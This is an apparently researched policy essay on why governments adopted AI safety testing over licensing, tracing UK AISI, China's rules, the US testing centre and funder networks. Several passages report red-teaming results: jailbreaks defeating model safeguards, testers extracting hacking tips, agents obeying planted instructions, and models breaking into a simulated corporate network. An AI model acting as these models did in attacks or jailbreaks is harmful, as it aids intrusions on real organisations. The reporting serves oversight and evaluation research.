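In VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*, Clark said the proposal "doesn't require anything too wild". Congress could adopt it without deciding which models were dangerous or who should be allowed to build them. It also suited Anthropic, because NIST has no power to refuse a company permission to build a model. But Anthropic described the funding as a complement to audits and legislation. The NIST figures also support its claim that the government could not yet assess the models it was debating.

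### Sunak's argument for understanding AI first

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made the best-known version of the argument on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, and that they did not always fully understand what their models could become capable of. He said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, but that Britain would not "rush to regulate" because no one could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". He announced an AI Safety Institute that would examine new models to find out what each could do.

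However, lack of understanding was Sunak's second reason for avoiding new laws. His first was that Britain would always presume in favour of encouraging innovation, which he called a point of principle. A government with that presumption might have made the same choice even if it had employed many AI researchers.

Sunak's later statements also suggest that ignorance was not the main obstacle to a law. If it had been, hiring experts should have brought one closer. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, yet Computing (2024) quotes Sunak as writing that regulation too often stifles innovators and that "It's why we are not legislating". The Labour government that replaced his in July 2024 said it would seek binding rules for the most powerful models, but introduced no such bill in its first year.

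Some academics rejected the claim of ignorance. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), called it "overly bleak" and said it overlooked a great deal of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. His objection is strong for harms such as discrimination, which researchers had measured for years, but weaker for the dangers Sunak described at most length, such as help with biological weapons, because tests for those were only months old.

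Waiting also carries a risk, known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but does not know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and it is hard to change. Anthropic's *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026) describes this dilemma as a major concern in 2023 and 2024, along with the problem that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated economic trade-offs. The lack of information is a reason to wait, but the dilemma is a reason not to wait too long, so testing appealed to governments as a way to shorten the wait.

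But a government that wants to learn about AI can require companies to disclose information. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that they need to know when to step in before catastrophically dangerous systems exist. It recommends, at a minimum, laws that require developers to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of hardware, and that protect employees who speak out. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required some reporting of this kind. A shortage of experts is therefore a good reason to gather information before setting limits on models, but it does not explain why Britain left companies free to withhold it.

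### Hiring in Britain

Britain had announced the body that became the institute in April 2023, with £100 million in funding. At first its purpose was broader than safety. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, it was to speed up the country's capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. By September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and was concentrating on evaluating risks.

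In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described how little it started with. The department's one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had interrupted his PhD to join in April and had three years of experience. The report quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said in May that nobody in government could get AI regulation right. The taskforce treated this as a problem to solve by hiring, and counted its researchers' combined years of experience to measure its progress:

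| Date | Technical staff in Britain |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | One frontier AI researcher, with 3 years of experience |
| September 2023 | A team with more than 50 years of combined experience |
| October 2023 | A team with 150 years of combined experience |
| May 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers |
| 2026 | More than 100 technical staff |

One senior professor can add decades to a team's combined experience, and the figure does not show whether the team can run a good test. But later headcounts confirm that the team did grow. Few civil service teams recruit this fast, especially when AI companies are competing for the same people.

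The taskforce also used outside experts. It worked with ARC's evaluation team, which had tested GPT-4, on risks just beyond the abilities of existing models, and with Trail of Bits, a security company, on hacking. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, joined temporarily to develop tests of social effects. A licensing office can use outside advisers too, but it has to take responsibility for the decision, and a company refused a license would challenge in court whether the office had really made that decision itself. A research team can work with whoever is available and say in its report who did what.

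Before the taskforce, the British government had technical staff but lacked people who could combine knowledge of security with knowledge of how language models work. Signals intelligence agencies such as Britain's GCHQ, whose head sat on the taskforce's advisory board, employ many mathematicians and hackers. In its second report, the taskforce called itself the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

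Testing is now harder to describe as a cheap first step for governments. UK AISI has £66 million a year. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, along with £100 million for a national laboratory on AI and biological threats. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) puts the cost of running an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year and says an AI regulator might cost more. A testing body can start with one researcher, but it soon needs a budget not far below a regulator's to keep up with the best models.

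### Access to unreleased models

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to analyse products on the market, and stated in a footnote that governments should not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. This avoided a problem that their successors ran into, because testers who follow this rule need nobody's permission. UK AISI worked this way in April 2024, when it tested several publicly available models and found that even basic jailbreaks could defeat their safeguards.

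But testing a public model cannot give a warning before release, which governments wanted after Bletchley. They needed access to unreleased models, which only the companies could give. The taskforce believed it had secured this access. It reported in September 2023 that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to give it "deep model access", and in October Sunak said that companies had already trusted Britain with "privileged access to their models".

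In early 2024 it became unclear how much access UK AISI had to developers' models. In February, POLITICO's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024) noted that the institute said it had started testing models before release. Later that spring, a Center for AI Safety newsletter cited further POLITICO reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models before release and that only Google DeepMind had done so. In May, the Ada Lovelace Institute likewise wrote that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the access it requested to their latest models.

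That month UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) was more positive. It described "real engagement" from leading companies on testing before release, but its only example was one unnamed frontier model. Both accounts could be true if only one company had cooperated, because testing would have begun but most developers would still not be taking part, as the institute's critics complained.

People also disagreed about whether the companies had broken a promise. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to give UK AISI their latest models before release. But the chair's statement from Bletchley contained no such promise. Ministers had spoken as if there were a firm agreement, but the public could not check its terms. Clark, by then defending Anthropic's record, told a reporter that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult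 to implement.

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that testers usually had too little access to models. They could normally send prompts to a model and read its answers, but they could not inspect its training data or be sure that they were testing the version the public would get. The institute wanted Parliament to let UK AISI and other regulators demand models and training data.

Companies later cooperated more, without such a law. OpenAI and Anthropic signed research and testing agreements with the US government in August 2024, according to a Reuters report cited in ARI's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). The American and British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, DSIT, its parent department, quoted Dario Amodei as saying Anthropic would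 continue to work closely with the institute.

Companies that cooperate get skilled testers at public expense. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how a UK AISI team led by Xander Davies took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Davies said. A company can stop cooperating if the results become more trouble than they are worth. UK AISI's larger staff has made it more useful to companies but has not given it a right to see their models.

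### China's security assessments

China is a good test of this explanation because its government had far more control over technology companies and did not need their goodwill. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies issued interim rules for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August. A company offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people had to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. The rules did not cover research or products that the public could not use.

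China also chose testing, but for a different purpose. Its rules required services to uphold "core socialist values" and banned content that incites people to overthrow the state or damages national unity. They also covered discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. Under technical guidance that followed in February 2024, companies had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers had to be acceptable. These tests mostly measure what a service tells its users, whereas the Western evaluations of 2023 were meant to find out what a model could help someone do.

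Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the general public at the end of August 2023, once the authorities had cleared them. Formally, the rules required assessment and filing, but for public chatbots the process worked much like a licence.

The examples of China and the European Union weaken the claim that governments could not write binding rules for a technology they did not understand. China published draft rules less than five months after the release of ChatGPT and final rules three months later. The EU agreed on its AI Act before its AI Office had hired the people to enforce it. Most governments had not made binding rules for advanced AI by May 2024, and the Ada Lovelace Institute names China and the EU as the notable exceptions.

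But Chinese officials had an advantage over a British or American licensing office because they already knew what they wanted to forbid. They had censored the internet for two decades and had required companies to file details of recommendation algorithms since 2022. A censor can read a chatbot's answer and decide whether it is acceptable without knowing how the model works. No government had a comparable standard for how much a model may help with making a virus, or how well it may hack, before it is too dangerous to release.

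China's example suggests that the lack of a clear standard mattered more than the shortage of technical staff. A state that knows what it wants to ban can make testing compulsory and leave much of the work to the companies. Governments worried about catastrophic abilities did not know where to set the limit, so they had reason to treat testing as research at first. The lack of a standard does not explain why the tests were voluntary, since Britain and the United States could have required companies to hand over models for study without setting a pass mark. They mostly relied on cooperation because they did not want to burden the industry.

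### The Zero Energy test

UK AISI's latest hacking test gives some idea of what three years of hiring achieved. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate zones for office work, system management and research, with protections that include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators.

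UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the builders of Zero Energy did not deliberately leave any way in. This made it harder for evaluators as well as for models, because evaluators had to follow attacks they had not planned, whereas on The Last Ones they could count known steps. Each model began with a computer connected to the network but no login for it, and had to recover the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research zone.

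| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier networks. A government with one AI researcher could not have run such a test or recognised that the behaviour was new.

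The institute still needs outside help with its tests. For this one, the American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The evaluators also misconfigured a router, which let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. UK AISI disclosed this error and other limits of the test: nobody was defending the network during the attacks, some Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the simulation lacked the cloud services that most real companies rely on. The results are therefore strong evidence that the two newer models are much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but weaker evidence about how easily they could break into a particular real company.

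The institute could measure models well, but it could not predict their progress. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that it had expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer". If a government postpones a decision until it knows more, models may pass the point at which it meant to act while it is still building the test.

The institute still depended on OpenAI's cooperation, because the test required switching off the safeguards of models that run on the company's servers, which outsiders cannot easily do. The test covered only OpenAI's models, though UK AISI expects to test other companies' models too. After the results came out, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to review their risk assessments. UK AISI could inform that advice but could not order OpenAI to restrict a model.

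### The American centre in 2026

By contrast, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, calls the American testing centre "tiny". The centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although most leading AI companies are American. Even before staff costs, that would cover little more than two programmes like the $4.2 million one costed earlier for a single model.

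CAISI also lacks a permanent head. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the centre's parent institute has run both. The centre has stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

This decline happened partly because testing bodies are so easy to set up. A government can create one without passing a law, so it has nothing to repeal if it later neglects it. A licensing office would be harder to abandon. Companies can carry on as before when a testing centre loses its director, but they could not release their products until a licensing office processed their applications, and they would complain if nobody did.

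The decline also counts against the idea that governments chose testing mainly to learn. Governments needed technical knowledge more in 2026 than in 2023, because AI agents had by then broken into real companies' systems. An administration that wanted to understand AI before regulating it would have had good reason to expand the centre. President Trump's order of June 2026 did turn to government experts, but mainly those at the National Security Agency, which had many more technical staff.

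OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has urged policymakers to increase the centre's funding and support. OpenAI may value competent testers for the reasons Davies described, and a federal testing centre is also easier for a company to accept than a regulator or differing state laws.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear officials could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry.

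## Whether testing was politically neutral

Critics who fear that officials will alter the American centre's findings assume that honest test results deserve trust. Much of the appeal of testing in 2023 came from the same belief. People could call for tests and seem to be asking only for facts, without taking a side in a political argument as they would by calling for licensing or a pause.

At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 25 July 2023, Richard Blumenthal proposed testing by "objective third parties" or, preferably, by a new agency (*Oversight of A.I*, 2024). When Dario Amodei of Anthropic said his company tried to make its models ethical, Josh Hawley replied that ethics was "in the eye of the beholder" and depended on who controlled the technology. The same objection applies to tests, because someone has to choose what they measure.

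### Why officials rely on numbers

The historian Theodore Porter explained the political appeal of measurement in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and, more briefly, in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). Porter thinks heavy use of numbers is more often a sign of weakness than a way for experts to take power, which is how critics often see it. Officials whom everyone trusts can use their own judgement, but those who face suspicious rivals, courts or politicians need a rule to point to. They gain influence by seeming to have no choice, which Porter calls "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence".

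His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law allowed it to build a flood-control project only if it found that the benefits exceeded the costs. Railways and electricity companies, which stood to lose business, attacked its figures, so the Corps had to explain its methods in increasing detail. Then the Corps and another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice depend on whether flood control or irrigation would bring more benefit, but the agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. To avoid another one, the government moved towards uniform methods, which reduced the agencies' independence.

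Porter's theory fits the bodies that took up AI testing. NIST cannot refuse a company permission to release a model, and UK AISI has no legal right to see one, so publishing results gives them influence they would otherwise lack. The theory fits the computing thresholds of 2023 even better. The number of operations used to train a model does not measure its danger, but an official who applies that number is hard to accuse of favouritism. The American and European thresholds still differed by a factor of ten, much as the Corps and the Bureau had disagreed about the same river.

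Government weakness cannot be the whole explanation, because China's government had ample power over its technology companies and still set a numerical pass mark for chatbots. It may have done so because a number makes it easier to hold many companies to one rule.

### The standards metaphor

Abdu and Jacobs make a related argument about AI evaluations, starting with technical standards such as those for medical devices and food safety. Most standards are voluntary, so they work only if people accept them. People accept them partly because experts write them and partly because the experts follow an agreed procedure. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has strict voting rules, requires a balance of interests and has a policy for dealing with opposing views.

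AI evaluations rarely go through a procedure like the one used to set standards. According to Abdu and Jacobs, developers often create them in isolation and with little concern for conflicts of interest. But companies and governments describe evaluations in the language of standards, so evaluations gain the trust that the procedure was meant to justify. Abdu and Jacobs call this the standards metaphor. It makes a test look settled and impartial, and its score look like a fair substitute for the value the test is named for, such as safety. It also suggests that the test works equally well for every group of people.

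The last step in the argument is that if evaluations count as standards, the people who write them are treated as qualified to set standards. Authority then moves from regulators and specialists in subjects such as civil rights and consumer protection to AI experts, many of whom work for the companies. Abdu and Jacobs give the example of OpenAI, which describes itself as "leading the way in safety" and cites its own work on child safety, bias and elections. Some test designers are open about their political aims. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, calls benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers".

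The argument is weaker for tests of hacking and biological weapons, because AI experts have not replaced other specialists in those fields. A security company helped UK AISI build its hardest simulated network, and the 2026 biology trial took place in a real laboratory. The argument is stronger for tests of discrimination, which the people affected have rarely helped design.

Standards have political problems too. Abdu and Jacobs note that powerful companies may push for complicated standards to keep out competitors, and that in the 1980s groups of private firms began writing standards without consulting widely. So they do not expect AI evaluations to become neutral just by becoming more like standards. They want governments to make sure that people agree on standards before anyone designs the tests, and that the public has representatives in both steps.

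### Amodei's testimony of July 2023

At the July hearing, Amodei asked for money to improve the science of testing. Abdu and Jacobs read his request as a case for research now and regulation later.

The full testimony does not support this reading. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) makes three recommendations, and Abdu and Jacobs quote only from the third and from a closing remark. The second recommendation is that new models "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release. The White House commitments, announced four days earlier, already bound some companies to this kind of testing. Amodei suggested that Congress make the tests compulsory for all models and require a pass before deployment. He saw a real possibility that this would slow AI development substantially, and wrote that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".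 In his spoken statement he told the senators that "private action is not enough" and that government security experts should do some of the testing.

Abdu and Jacobs end their quotation from Amodei's testimony with his remark that funding measurement "makes these rigorous standards meaningful". They leave out the part where he had described those standards, which he wanted the government to impose on American companies. He did not ask Congress to wait for the results of the research. His proposal, which he described as testing, would have kept a model off the market until it passed a test. Such a law is close to a licence, which made his proposal one of the stricter policies of 2023.

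Amodei's testimony is better evidence for the other claim, that tests contain hidden political choices. He wanted national security risks to have "top priority in testing" because they were near-term and severe. He said tests "could also" cover bias, misinformation, privacy and copyright. A civil rights organisation might have put those issues first.

Amodei's main evidence came from a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. They found that AI models could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models could fill in all of them within two to three years. He described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. Publishing the details could have helped an attacker, but withholding them meant the public had to take Anthropic's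 measurements on trust while Congress considered how to regulate the company.

### Why a test can be useful anyway

A test can help settle an argument even if its designer had political reasons for choosing it. Suppose one senator wants to license models that can attack company networks and another opposes all licensing. Both can use UK AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. They may still disagree about the law, but they no longer need to argue about whether any model can complete such a simulation. Abdu and Jacobs accept that governing by evaluation "is not the problem", but they object to hiding the political choices inside it.

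Fixed tests can also protect companies and the public from biased officials. In an interview, Porter and Florin discuss a welfare system in which a few officials use their own judgment to decide who needs help. Porter warns that such officials may favour people close to them, and that the system would be especially bad for anyone they see as different. He says that strict rules enforce "a kind of equality". An AI regulator without fixed tests could favour companies with friends in government. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 over an undisclosed security concern, outsiders had no published threshold to help them judge whether the department would have treated another company the same way.

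Experience with environmental risks suggests that a test can keep its authority after people admit that it involves political choices. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that everyone in environmental risk assessment knows that values and assumptions affect the calculations, and that the field is stronger for admitting it. Abdu and Jacobs, however, cite a prediction by the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman that taking the politics of standards seriously could make them less useful to governments.

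In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) take a similar view of AI systems used in diplomacy. They call defining success "partly a political act" because governments pursue several aims at once, but they think simplified tests can still be useful for limited tasks.

### The American institute's new aims

The US AI Safety Institute is a good test of neutrality because it passed between presidents with very different politics. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 3 June 2025. Its subjects still included hacking and biological and chemical weapons, which he called "demonstrable risks". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that he added "malign foreign influence" from American adversaries' AI systems. He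 also told the centre to represent American interests abroad and guard against burdensome regulation there.

Lutnick presented the change as a break with politics. MeriTalk quotes his complaint that officials had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Carvao (2025) found his language somewhat contradictory, since he promised both that the centre would uphold national security standards and that these standards would not limit innovators.

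The new duties also gave the centre a conflict of interest. If it found that American models were dangerous, foreign governments could use its results to justify the rules it was supposed to oppose.

### Choices in the DeepSeek evaluation

The centre's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much a tester has to decide. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to evaluate advanced Chinese models, so politicians chose the target. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September, summarises tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The table compares three of the centre's choices with alternatives.

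| Choice | What the centre did | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm | Counted how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party | Counted misleading narratives that favour any government, including the American one |
| Which threshold | Set no pass mark for resisting a common jailbreak; DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests, the American models 8% | Set one in advance: with a limit of 10%, the American models as a group would have passed, but with a limit of 5% they would have failed too |
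| Which comparison | Compared the cost of DeepSeek's best model with that of one American model, which was 35% cheaper for similar performance | Compared it with every American model of similar ability |

Not all of these choices favoured the American companies. In the security tests the centre used DeepSeek's most secure model, which made the Chinese company look better than an average of its models would have. The announcement states that DeepSeek's models are more expensive than comparable American ones, but its evidence covers only one American model. It also reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones, without giving the rates. This could mean 4% against 1%, or 80% against 20%, and a user would worry much more about the second.

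None of this makes the results false. The gap between 94% and 8% is so wide that almost any reasonable threshold would separate the two groups. A company that wants an AI agent to handle its email also has good reason to care that DeepSeek's agents were on average 12 times as likely to obey instructions planted by an attacker. Outsiders can check the results on the public benchmarks, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but they cannot check the results on the benchmarks that the centre kept private.

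Lutnick went well beyond the results when he said they made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The only foreign models the centre had tested came from one Chinese company, DeepSeek, so it had no evidence about foreign AI in general. NIST also listed lower usage among DeepSeek's shortcomings, which matters in a trade rivalry but does not make a model unsafe.

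### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which made political neutrality something to assess. It directed federal agencies to buy language models only if they met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order covered only government purchases, so companies could still sell other models to the public. Abdu and Jacobs list the order among recent events that exposed the politics in AI measurement.

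Biden's order had told red teams to look for discriminatory outputs. Trump's order was aimed at models whose developers had, in his view, gone too far in correcting for discrimination. The 2023 DEF CON event included a task for each fault. Testers can look for both, but they still have to decide how much each one matters.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 4 stereotype a group and 8 overcorrect. After its developer retrains it, 8 stereotype and 4 overcorrect, so the total number of faults is still 12. Even if two testers agree on these counts, one who thinks stereotyping is worse will say the model has become less neutral, while one who thinks overcorrection is worse will say it has become more neutral.

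### The dispute over British testing

In September 2026 the Trump administration asked American companies not to give UK AISI new models until after release. It soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing an 11 October report in *The Telegraph*, states that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could again give the British early access without coming into conflict with the administration.

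The newspaper reports no reason for the request. Officials may have worried, reasonably, about sharing powerful hacking tools before American agencies had examined them. They may also have disliked a foreign government having a say in decisions about American products. Early results warn a government of new dangers and give it a chance to influence the company before release, so it matters who gets them. If testing served only to measure a model accurately, Washington would have had little reason to turn away a second team of skilled testers from an allied country.

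The episode also showed that UK AISI needs the US government's goodwill as well as the companies'. The reversal came as the administration was becoming more open to safety rules. On 9 October its AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

### What survived the change of president

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's order, which ended the duty to report test results, but he kept the testing centre. According to NIST (2025), the centre stayed within NIST and became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. A taskforce on national security testing, set up under Biden, also survived and was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its experts come from the Commerce, Defense,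 Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

International work also continued. NIST lists a joint project by the American and British institutes and a set of testing practices from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, whose name does not include the word "safety". In June 2026, Trump issued his own order on advanced models and based it on tests of their hacking ability.

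The aims of testing changed much more than the institutions did. Discrimination had been an official concern under Biden. Under Trump, the government added Chinese propaganda, foreign influence and ideological bias, and used test results to promote American products. Hacking and biological and chemical weapons were official concerns under both presidents. Testing came closest to being neutral on these dangers, because hardly anyone in either party wants a chatbot to help terrorists make a biological weapon.

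It is harder to say why testing survived. Its neutral appearance probably helped, since a new administration could keep the staff and methods while giving them different work. But Trump kept the voluntary part of Biden's policy and dropped the compulsory part. An administration that wanted to avoid burdening AI companies would have done the same even if it had considered testing political.

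## Whether a small network of people and funders explains the agreement

Many of the people involved in the agreement on testing had worked together or taken money from the same funder. Companies, safety researchers and governments may therefore have agreed partly because the same few people were advising all of them. The explanations so far assume that each group had its own reasons to support testing.

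If a small network explains the agreement, the same people should have written many of the main papers, staff should have moved from companies and research groups into government testing bodies, a few funders should have supported many of the groups, and official texts should repeat the network's ideas. There is some evidence of all this. But specialists in any small field know each other, and it is harder to tell whether governments would have chosen another policy if they had taken advice elsewhere.

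### Shared authors and job moves

Markus Anderljung was one of the seven GovAI researchers who ran the 2023 expert survey. He also helped write the paper by Shevlane and colleagues and was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Treating the three papers as the work of independent groups would therefore overstate how much experts agreed. Schuett and colleagues wrote that their survey results could also help American regulators set priorities, inform the debate on the EU AI Act and help Britain draft its own rules.

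Some authors later went into government. Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI when she co-wrote the Shevlane paper and *Frontier AI Regulation*. She later became UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

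Paul Christiano was involved in nearly every part of this history. He worked at OpenAI, then founded ARC, which tested GPT-4. He co-wrote the Shevlane paper, developed much of the idea behind responsible scaling policies and sat on the advisory board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

Outside testers have similar ties. METR's chief executive, for example, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Critics argue that evaluators who have friends at AI companies, and are likely to work there later, may share the companies' blind spots and hesitate to criticise them. Defenders reply that people also move between banks and financial regulators, because few others understand the subject, and that critics should point to bad decisions rather than past jobs. A job move alone does not show that anyone softened a result, but it makes the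 label "independent" less reassuring.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Holden Karnofsky worked, got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made preventing an AI catastrophe one of its priorities. By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. The recipients had very different roles:

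| Recipient | Support | Role |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, a research organisation | $16 million in 2023, $2.5 million in 2024 | Advised the White House on Biden's AI order |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $2.9 million to start; $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another Moskovitz and Tuna foundation | Places technology specialists in government |
| Rethink Priorities | $2.7 million in 2022 to study AI governance | Funds a think tank on frontier AI |
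| Apollo Research | Early funding | Tests models |
| Center for AI Safety | Some funding | Published the 2023 statement on extinction |
| Future of Life Institute | Some funding | Published the letter calling for a pause |
| OpenAI | Early funding | Trains frontier models |

The 2023 total for RAND comes from a 2024 letter by Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) confirms $10.5 million of it, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. The later gift paid for a policy training programme and a research fund, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024).

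One funder therefore supported a company, a group that tests companies' models and an organisation that advised the government on AI rules. But it also funded the institute that asked for a pause, so it did not support only one policy.

Some of the ties also don't show up in grants. Eric Gastfriend told Matsakis that he was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, and Daniel Colson said that anonymous donors from technology and finance had first funded his AI Policy Institute. Neither group appears in a list of Open Philanthropy's grants. Yet both men held ideas in common with the network before they had any policy to promote. Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard, and Colson had helped run a project to start such groups at every college.

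### POLITICO's report on fellows in Washington

In October 2023 POLITICO reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings. Chuck Schumer, who was leading the Senate's work on AI, relied on senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a funded fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government.

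POLITICO reported that critics feared the network would turn Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from more immediate rules that would restrict technology firms. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest in fellows working on policies that mattered to their funder.

Horizon, which ran the fellowship, rejected the criticism. It told the Washington Examiner (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*) that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices decide what fellows work on. It also says it does not select fellows for their opinions. A person close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with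 Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken fellows.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* describes Horizon's purpose as supplying technical knowledge that policymakers lacked, and they did need it. But an organisation can influence policy without instructing its fellows, because it decides whom to train and what to teach them. A senator's office with no other AI specialist would probably rely heavily on a fellow provided free.

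The published evidence of what fellows did concerns export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China, rather than capability evaluations. Two of Horizon's own profiles mention work on these controls. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill on chip exports. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

The fellowships also did not produce a law on testing. POLITICO's most striking examples were in Congress, but the American agreements of 2023 came from the White House. If well-placed fellows could decide policy, Blumenthal's licensing framework should have been more likely than most to become law.

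### Ahmed and colleagues on the culture of AI safety

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed academic study of the network. It examines how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself, and covers four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the 2024 study's method as ethnography, the close observation of a group's practices.

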